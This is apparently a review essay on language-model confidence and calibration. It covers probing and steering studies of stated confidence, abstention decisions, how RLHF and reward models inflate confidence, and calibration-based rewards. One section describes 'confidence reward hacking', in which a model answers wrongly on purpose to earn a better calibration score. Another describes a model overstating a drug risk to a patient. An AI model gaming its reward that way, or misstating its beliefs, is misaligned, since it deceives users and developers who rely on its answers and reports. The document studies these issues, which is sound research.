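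The last experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared in earlier layers. With the original prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break made no difference, possibly because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens between them.

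These experiments provide strong evidence that a stored signal exists, but weaker evidence that the model computes nothing on request. Nearly four-fifths of the ratings stayed the same when Kumaran and colleagues blocked the direct route from the line break, and they describe storage as the main route rather than the only one. They also began their prompt by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier, which may have encouraged it to evaluate that answer. The model might do less of this in an ordinary conversation.

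The main pattern also appeared with mathematics and exam questions, with numerical ratings, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers, overwriting the activations at the line break did not disrupt the ratings. Probes could read similar information from the model's written reasoning, so the model may have had other copies of that information to use.

### More information than token probabilities

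Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal was only a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Six such summaries, including the average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

They also intervened at the token just before the answer, whose activations determine the answer's first word. Steering, patching and overwriting the activations there did not change the rating. This suggests that the model does not get its stated confidence directly from how strongly it favoured the words it chose. Stated confidence and token probabilities can be expected to differ somewhat, since token probabilities also reflect wording.

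Despite the additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Much of what the stored signal adds may have little to do with whether the answer is right, though Kumaran and colleagues call it a richer evaluation of answer quality.

### Choosing whether to answer

A signal that affects only the confidence a model states would not be a credence, because a credence also has to guide behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, tests whether confidence guides a model's decision to answer a question or decline. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 short factual questions with four options each, and ran the experiment in four phases.

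In the first phase, each model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, recalibrated using separate questions. In another prompt, they asked the model to express its confidence using one of the ten phrases.

In the second, they added an option to decline. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its recalibrated confidence was about 77%. This confidence affected the decision roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia.

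The third phase used steering on Gemma, which declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The rate changed steadily with the strength of the steering, and Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires this kind of graded effect.

But the steering direction partly represents a preference for answering, not just confidence. The researchers constructed it by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with cases in which that preference was weak. Adding the direction would therefore make the model decline less often, whatever role confidence plays. The researchers also attribute 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the "decline" option. It is therefore unsurprising that the measure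 accounts for most of the change in how often the model declined.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models' decisions depended on both their confidence and the threshold, but not always in the right proportion. GPT-4o declined too often. At a confidence of 80%, it declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. Like the matched decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study, this phase partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

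In the first two phases, stated confidence helped predict which questions each of the four models would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. This suggests that stated confidence is connected to whatever guides the decision to decline. It was still worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

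### Standing by an answer and being right

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined this pattern in eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. A later prompt showed the model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Each model gave its rating before any prompt mentioned this choice.

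Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model later withheld its answer than of whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher for withholding, averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. The models' decisions were still partly sensible, since they withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

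A perfectly calibrated model could also show such a gap. Suppose it gives half its answers 60% confidence and the other half 90%, and withholds every answer below 75%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, because the decisions depend only on confidence. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because whether a particular answer is right depends partly on chance.

To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, for the four models that did not reason. The remainder still predicted whether a model would withhold an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). He concludes that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

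Mistaken beliefs could produce the same result. Suppose a model wrongly treats its memory for names as more reliable than its memory for dates. It would state more confidence in names and stand by them more often, without being right more often. Its stated confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, but a poor one. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the signal.

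The result is fairly encouraging about sincerity, because the stated beliefs of an honest but poorly informed speaker would also match the speaker's later decisions better than they match the facts. It is less encouraging for users who rely on stated confidence to spot errors.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before the choice between answering and withholding was presented. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. Just before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had answered.

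The decision probe also did better, by about 0.12, than a prediction that combined token probabilities with both kinds of stated confidence. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its later decision that its stated confidence leaves out. The correctness probe did no better than the same combination, so there is little reason to think that the model had a much more accurate estimate that it didn't state.

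He reports that the directions found by the two probes are almost exactly at right angles, and treats this as evidence that the directions represent separate things. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles.

His steering experiment avoids the main problem with the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. He derived the steering direction from high and low stated confidence, rather than from preferences about declining, and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it withheld few answers to begin with. The experiment used 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and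 token probabilities overlapped too much to be separated this way.

### Components that inflate the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using three sets of factual questions. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

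They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases, this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The researchers then traced which connections inside the model accounted for the reduction. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of the roughly 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two.

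They then steered the ten highest-ranked components away from high confidence. The table shows the results at the steering strength that produced the lowest calibration error on each set of questions.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
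| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

The improvement was large on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. But on the exam questions in MMLU, where always saying 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, Qwen's score after steering was still worse than that and Llama's was only slightly better. Steering made the stated numbers less inflated, but they were still not very informative.

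Simple recalibration can also remove most of this inflation. Fitting a curve that converts stated numbers into observed accuracy reduced Llama's error on PopQA to 0.008, though it required questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues present their own improvement mainly as evidence that they found components that cause the inflation, and they don't claim to outperform such methods.

These components appear to respond to which answer the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it was true. In one example, Qwen said that Henry Feilden was an architect, but the correct answer was "politician". Across the questions tested, Qwen's preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 on the study's scale when its answer was replaced with the correct one, by 7.7 when the replacement was another wrong answer of the same type, such as "priest", and by 8.7 when it was an absurd one, such as "board game".

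Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true. But a model that believed Feilden was an architect should lose confidence when shown any other occupation, including the right one. So the result fits a mistaken belief as well as a habit of giving high numbers.

It also applies only to some of the models' errors. The researchers chose cases in which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. When they ran the same search on cases in which the correct answer raised it, none of the top ten components were the same.

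### Do the findings fit together?

The four studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues located a signal that forms just after the answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues examined the final token, where the model produces the number. A model could store a useful signal and then inflate it when producing the number. If the stored signals for two answers corresponded to 60% and 40%, and later components added 30 points to each, the model would state 90% and 70%. Those numbers would be overconfident but would still rank the two answers correctly.

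Those numbers would also predict which answers the model withheld, regardless of whether it acted on the original 60% and 40% or the inflated 90% and 70%. A high AUROC for decisions therefore doesn't show which pair the model acts on. If it acts on the lower pair, it is overstating its confidence, but if it acts on the higher pair, it is sincerely overconfident.

Researchers could test this by weakening the inflating components and checking whether the model withholds more answers as its stated confidence falls. If its decisions stayed the same, the components would probably affect only the stated confidence. None of the four studies included this test. The study of inflated confidence also used different, smaller models, so it isn't known whether Gemma has similar components.

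The results of two of the studies seem to conflict on what Gemma has computed before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues found only weak traces of the later confidence rating in the activations at that point, and changing those activations had no effect on the rating. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, probes at the corresponding token explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The difference probably comes from the question format. The prompts in the second study included four options, which the model can compare before it answers, whereas with the open questions Kumaran and colleagues used, it has no answer to evaluate yet.

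### Probes that find unused information

A probe that disagrees with a model's stated confidence may not reveal what the model believes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer, and a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct gives 30%. The model might hold a credence of 30% and be overstating it. But the probe was trained on the researcher's answer key, so its 30% may reflect the fact that the question concerns an obscure person, which predicts mistakes but may play no part in how the model rates or uses its answers.

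Kumaran and colleagues found that probes at the token after the line break could recover both the correctness of the answer and the stated confidence, but steering at that token did not change the stated confidence. Evidence of a hidden credence therefore requires both a probe that reads it and an intervention that changes the model's decisions. Even then, a steering direction built from averages may change several things at once, such as confidence, caution and willingness to answer.

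### Beyond short factual questions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short, checkable answers, and forecasts may work differently. When a user asks for the chance that Kazakhstan will rename its capital by 2035, the model has no earlier answer to evaluate. The probability is the answer, and the model may reach it through several paragraphs of reasoning about politics. A confidence signal that forms after a trivia answer may play no part in that process.

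The internal experiments also used open models of at most 31 billion parameters. The studies report only behavioural results for GPT-4o and the other larger models. Three of the studies have the same lead author and come from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the steering experiments on abstention.

None of the four studies compared sensitive subjects with neutral ones. If a model overstates the risk of a drug, the exaggeration could arise while it evaluates the evidence or later, when it turns a stored estimate into a number. In the first case, its decisions should change too. Experiments on trivia can't show which happens. Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show whether post-training activated the inflating components or they were already active in the base models.

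## How does training after pretraining change a model's probabilities?

Pretraining rewards a model for giving calibrated probabilities to text, and most post-training does not. Post-training usually makes models more confident, both in their token probabilities and in the probabilities they state. This often worsens their calibration, but can improve it if the base model was underconfident. Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated probabilities, though the model may not act on them.

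### Why text prediction rewards calibration

In pretraining, the loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in passages like the one the model is reading, the next token is "B" 70% of the time and "C" 30% of the time. The average loss is

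−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

where q is now the probability of "B". The loss is 0.61 if the model gives "B" 70%, and 0.93 if it gives "B" 95%.

When an exam question comes with its answer key, the most likely next letter is also the one most likely to be right. This helps explain why base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice exams. But if most people who write about a myth believe it, the pretraining loss rewards the model for giving the myth a high probability. The loss also doesn't directly reward calibrated stated probabilities. It rewards a base model for giving the text "90%" a probability that matches how often people write it in similar passages, whether or not they are right.

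### Why ratings and correct answers don't

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for the whole answer. Suppose "B" has a 70% chance of being right, "C" has a 30% chance, and a right answer earns one point. If the model chooses "B" with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the token probability of "B" towards 100% even though its chance of being right is still 70%. Training on human ratings has the same effect. Tian and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the answers people prefer, rather than to match how often each answer occurs.

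Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength k, the best probability for each answer a is

q(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(R(a) / k)

where p(a) is its probability before this training and R(a) its reward. Suppose the model starts with 60% on "Astana" and 40% on "Almaty", the reward for "Astana" is one point higher, and k is 0.5. The probability of "Astana" then rises to 92%. The increase depends on the reward and on a setting the developer chose, and neither measures the strength of the evidence.

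Scoring only for correctness also encourages guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing.

### Early evidence and temperature scaling

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included reliability diagrams for the model before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on exam questions, but the match was much worse after post-training.

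In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated, but that temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration. This method raises every probability to the same power β, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With β = 0.5, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 81% and 19%. Researchers choose the β that gives the best logarithmic score on questions with known answers, then apply it to new questions. Adjusting this single number was enough to correct most of the problem, so RLHF had probably made that model's probabilities too extreme without destroying much of the information in them.

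Temperature scaling is less effective if training has made a model overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others, because it applies the same β to both. It also never changes which answer the model gives the highest probability.

Tian and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 70B with the version trained by RLHF. The training generally worsened the calibration of the token probabilities and made them less useful for deciding which answers to keep. On science questions, the trained model's confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.266 when estimated from ten sampled answers, and temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.189. When the model stated its confidence as a number, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.196 to 0.053. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because when all ten answers agree, the estimated confidence is 100% and temperature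 scaling cannot lower it.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

RLHF can also raise the confidence a model states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the reward model, which stands in for human raters during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then scores new answers.

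Researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The number was chosen at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two answers were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident one higher, even if people had rejected that answer in the original pair. When the researchers gave the better answer low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

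If a training prompt asks the model to state its confidence, this bias directly rewards it for stating high confidence. But Leng and colleagues also found worse calibration after ordinary RLHF, without requests for confidence added to the prompts. That model would have had little opportunity to earn a higher reward by writing "9" instead of "6". So either the bias raised the stated confidence less directly, perhaps because the reward model also gave higher scores to answers with an assertive tone, or something else raised it.

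Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence, so that it prefers high confidence for the answers people chose and low confidence for those they rejected. The other, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but removes the confidence line before scoring the answer. If r is that score, r̄ a running average of recent scores, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the model receives

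r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. For an answer that scores 2, the reward is 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores 0, the reward is −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

Both remedies gave a lower ECE than ordinary RLHF across six sets of questions, with similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points. When Leng and colleagues added requests for confidence to the prompts but kept the biased reward model, calibration was worse than with either remedy. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence.

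However, neither remedy uses a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C reward changes linearly with s, so a model would earn the most reward by stating 100% for every answer it expected to score above average and 0% for every other answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on trivia questions and found an ECE of 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, compared with 0.346 for Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training. The remedies may undo some of the harm from RLHF, but they don't reliably produce calibrated numbers.

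### Why some studies find an improvement

Exam questions have a right answer that a good model may know, so high confidence is often justified. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, instead asked about outcomes that nobody could predict with certainty from the information given. In their main test, they described 160,000 people from US census data using ten characteristics, such as age and occupation, and asked models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models chose between two lettered options, and the researchers read the token probability of each letter.

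Base models gave probabilities close to 50% for almost everyone, while instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%. Neither were well calibrated. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by an average of 7 percentage points before instruction tuning and overconfident by 22 points after it, and its ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.27. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.86, so tuning changed the scale of the probabilities without making them better at separating high earners from low earners.

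The tuned models kept giving extreme probabilities even when the evidence was weak. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B two characteristics, then added two more at a time. The standard deviation of its probabilities was between 0.02 and 0.06 before tuning and between 0.16 and 0.41 after, depending on how many characteristics it saw.

The contrast shrank when the researchers asked for a number, starting the reply with "0." and taking the two most likely digits. Eight of the nine tuned models had a lower ECE with this method than with lettered options. GPT-4o mini improved the most in relative terms, from 0.24 to 0.05. Cruz and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning worsens calibration for lettered answers but improves it for stated numbers. Their income results only weakly support the claim about stated numbers, since tuning lowered the ECE of those numbers in four pairs of models and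 raised it in the other four.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a similar split between token and stated probabilities. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised the ECE of the token probabilities in all nine comparisons, but lowered the ECE of the stated probabilities in six. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest why:

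| Questions | Accuracy, before and after tuning | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82.2%, 82.2% | 49.2%, 90.4% | 0.330, 0.085 |
| Academic and professional exams | 64.1%, 68.4% | 48.2%, 91.8% | 0.166, 0.237 |
| Common sense | 70.8%, 75.9% | 46.8%, 91.1% | 0.240, 0.159 |

Llama's average stated confidence rose from just under 50% before tuning to just over 90% afterwards on every set. The ECE fell on the science questions because the accuracy, 82%, is closer to 90% than to 49%. On the exams, where accuracy was lower, the same rise in confidence increased the ECE. So the improvement on the science questions doesn't show that Llama had become better at judging its answers.

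A model's ECE can also fall because its answers improve. In Cataneo (2026), *Resisting Correction*, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.28 on school mathematics, compared with 0.65 for the base version. A model that always stated 95% would show the same fall if its accuracy rose from 30% to 67%, with no change in its confidence. Cataneo credits RLHF for the improvement, but the two versions also differ in instruction tuning. The study covers only one small model, so it is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

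In a clearer example, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But a model with this accuracy would also score 0.37 if it always stated 100%, and the stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.50). On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Their claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration therefore holds only for the six other sets.

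### Rewarding accurate confidence

An obvious remedy is to reward the model with a proper scoring rule for its stated confidence, but used alone, this can reward deliberate mistakes. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score.

Damani and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a point for being right. Their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a model that states confidence q

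reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model does best by stating p, which earns it p² on average. Since p² rises with p, it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score doesn't always work in the same way, because its penalties have no upper limit. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 50% chance of being right, and it could instead give an answer that is certainly wrong. If it states the right confidence each time, its expected rewards are:

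| Reward | Best answer, 50% | Wrong answer, 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.19 | 0 |

Under the last two rewards, a model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), and report that it can happen when models train on ordinary datasets. They also derive the conditions under which a reward rules it out. For example, the Brier score can have at most the same weight as the point for correctness.

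Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score safely by separating answering from expressing confidence. The model answers first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only how the model produces its confidence. This means that changing the answer can't improve the score.

A proper reward can still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues describe one that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for an incorrect one, where q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% maximizes the expected reward. Stating 90% lowers it by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.047. With the Brier score, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases. When a model can't learn to be perfectly calibrated, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily tend to leave it less confident. A developer could therefore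 make a model state lower confidence through the choice of reward, without any safety training.

### Results on familiar and new questions

These rewards greatly reduce calibration error on questions like those used in training. The reduction is usually smaller on other questions:

| Training | Compared with | ECE on similar questions | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | No further training | 0.346 to 0.023 | Medical 0.448 to 0.115, common sense 0.282 to 0.293 |
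| RLCR, combining facts | Reward for correctness only | 0.37 to 0.03 | 0.46 to 0.21 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Reward for correctness only | 0.26 to 0.10 | 0.49 to 0.25 |

Accuracy changed little in most of these comparisons. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia experiment, AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, so the model got better at separating correct answers from wrong ones and did not just lower all its probabilities. On the common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, although ECE did not improve.

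RLCR seems to generalize better from some training questions than from others. Damani and colleagues trained one version on questions that require combining facts, and randomly removed relevant paragraphs so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. This version's AUROC on other kinds of questions was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the version trained on mathematics. Missing evidence may train a model to detect when it lacks information, which would be useful in many subjects.

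Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the RLCR training on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model on a different mix of questions. Its ECE was 0.22 on mathematics and 0.20 on other subjects, where ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.50. Its AUROC on the other subjects was only 0.54, so most of the improvement there must have come from the model stating lower probabilities.

Their own method, RL-ARC, achieved 0.18 and 0.16. The model gives its confidence q in the answer and its confidence c in the reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a multiple of (q − c)² when the answer is right, or minus a multiple of c² when it is wrong.

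The extra penalty makes it profitable for the model to understate its confidence. If both multiples are 1 and the answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is

q = p / [1 + p(1 − p)]

For a 50% chance, this is 40%. A model that maximised this reward would therefore understate its confidence. On unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident, this can lower the ECE even if the model is no better at telling which answers are right. That fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUROC on the other subjects was 0.54 with either method. For the newer Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC also raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69, so understated confidence can't explain all of RL-ARC's advantage.

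### Matching hedges to sampled answers

Developers can also teach a model to express the variation in its own answers, without using an answer key. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. They added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the other samples were compatible with it. For example, an answer compatible with 60% of them was hedged with "likely". They then trained the model on the hedged answers.

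The training raised OLMo 2 13B's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions from the same collection as the training questions, and from 0.53 to 0.76 and 0.77 on two other collections. On this measure, which comes from Yona and colleagues, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Before this training, asking the model to hedge produced scores of only 0.58 to 0.60. The training also reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

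The trained model sometimes answers a question by rejecting its own suggestion. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This happens because the method adds a hedge that makes an answer sound improbable when it conflicts with most of the other samples.

Like other sampling-based methods, this one misses mistakes that a model makes every time, so it can't correct the narrowing of answers that reinforcement learning can cause.

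### A credence or a separate skill?

Suppose a model stated 95% confidence in a certain kind of answer before training with a proper scoring rule, and states 60% afterward, which matches its accuracy. It may now be reporting its credence, or it may have learned to produce numbers that score well without using them for anything else. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the stated number and the outcome.

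Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their training gives models a general awareness of their confidence. A probe trained on the internal activations separated right trivia answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.586 for the untrained model's stated confidence. Training may therefore have taught the model to base its stated confidence on information it already had. As with other probes, though, this result doesn't show that the model was already acting on that information.

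Comparing the RLCR model with a separately trained judge could show whether it has learned something about itself. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read a question and a worked solution and estimate the chance that the answer was right. On questions like those in training, this judge had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, close to RLCR's 0.03 and 0.69. On other questions, RLCR's AUROC was clearly higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.58. However, the RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, its ECE on other questions rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the judge's 0.24. Much of what it learned may therefore be a way of checking written work, which it could apply equally well to solutions it didn't write.

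The RLCR model's stated confidence was also fairly coherent. When the model analysed the same answer several times, it usually stated similar numbers. On questions like those in training, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers summed to about 1. On other questions the sums were too high, though closer to 1 than after ordinary training. This coherence makes it less likely that the numbers are arbitrary, but a well-trained separate skill could produce equally coherent numbers.

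Sun and colleagues' hail forecasts are more direct evidence. Rewarding accurate probabilities hardly improved Qwen3-8B's decisions in separate chats, which suggests that much of what that small model learned was a skill separate from making decisions. RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, which might connect them more closely, but it doesn't reward decisions based on the confidence.

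To tell the possibilities apart, researchers would need to measure the model's decisions both before and after training. They could offer it the choice to submit an answer or withhold it, with several different penalties for being wrong, in chats that don't contain its stated confidence. In the example, there are three main possibilities:

| States, before and after | Acts as if, before and after | Likely explanation |
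|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60% | 60%, 60% | Training made the report match a credence the model already had |
| 95%, 60% | 95%, 60% | Training changed the credence and the report together |
| 95%, 60% | 95%, 95% | Training changed only the report |

Researchers could also steer the signal behind the stated number, as in the earlier experiments on withholding answers. If the number changed but the model's decisions didn't, the model would probably have learned to state the number as a separate skill.

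## Does safety training make stated probabilities too cautious?

Some forecasting researchers suspect that safety training, which teaches models to refuse, warn and be careful, also makes their stated probabilities too cautious. This is possible in principle, since Sun and colleagues found with hail forecasts that training can change the probability a model states without much changing its decisions. But different kinds of caution affect users differently.

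### What caution can change

Suppose a model believes a drug has a 5% chance of causing a serious side effect, and a patient asks about the risk. The model might say 15% to make sure the patient takes the risk seriously. This shading misleads the patient about what the model believes. The model might instead say that risks vary and suggest asking a doctor, which leaves the patient uninformed but not misled. Or it might say 5% and still advise against the drug, even though the benefits would justify a 10% risk. In that case the stated probability is sincere, but the model sets too low a limit on the risk it will accept when recommending the drug.

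Shading can also raise or lower a probability. Raising a 5% chance of disaster to 15% moves it closer to 50% and makes it more alarming. But if a hurricane has a 90% chance of hitting a city, moving closer to 50% makes the forecast less alarming. A model that avoids extreme numbers would say 80%, while one that errs on the side of alarm would say 95%. One that plays down risks to avoid causing panic might say 70%.

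### A system that rarely gave low probabilities

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, suggested that safety training had made their forecasting system hedge. The system searched for news, had two versions of GPT-4 make six forecasts for each question, and combined them. On 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd.

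On the questions used to tune it, the system beat the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. When the crowd's forecast was within 5 points of 0 or 100%, the system's Brier score was 0.04 worse than the crowd's, apparently because the system rarely gave very low probabilities. If the crowd's probabilities were right, that gap corresponds to a typical error of about 20 points, since 0.2² = 0.04.

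Halawi and colleagues also report that the system's accuracy on these questions was 7% higher, meaning its forecasts were more often on the right side of 50%. This would suggest that the system had the information to identify the right answers but gave probabilities too close to 50%. But the figure is puzzling if the comparison was with the crowd, because a well-calibrated crowd would be right at least 95% of the time on such questions, and the system could improve on that by at most 5 points.

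Their main example is a question about whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the crowd's forecast was 1% and the system's was 20%, although the system had retrieved articles from that day reporting that he had made no announcement. The model's written reasoning included a warning against being "excessively confident in either direction" because McCarthy had expressed uncertainty, but it didn't mention that only hours were left.

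In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a well-calibrated forecaster who avoids extreme numbers is giving the best estimate it can with what it knows, not hedging. The reader thought the McCarthy forecast showed a failure to understand the passage of time. One author replied that the models avoid values such as 5% even when the evidence supports those values, and that this need not hurt calibration. He accepted the point about McCarthy and warned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples.

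The reply is right about some cases. Suppose a model has a credence of 1% in each of 50 events and 39% in each of 50 others, but says 20% for all of them. About 20 of the 100 will happen, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but only because its two errors cancel. Now suppose it says 20% for 50 events in which its credence is 1% and for 50 others in which its credence really is 20%. Only about 10 of those 100 will happen, so the model will look underconfident.

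Halawi and colleagues found that their system was mildly too cautious. Events it considered very unlikely happened even less often than it predicted, and events it considered very likely happened more often. This is consistent with a little hedging. GPT-4 could also be hedging more than the calibration data show, if its credences were overconfident and the hedging happened to correct them.

The design of the system could also explain the moderate forecasts. Even with less weight on outliers, combining five forecasts of 2% with one of 30% gives about 4%. To limit overconfidence when training one of the two models, Halawi and colleagues also discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast. All 14 models they evaluated were instruction-tuned, so they had no base model for testing whether safety training, or even post-training in general,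 was responsible.

### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

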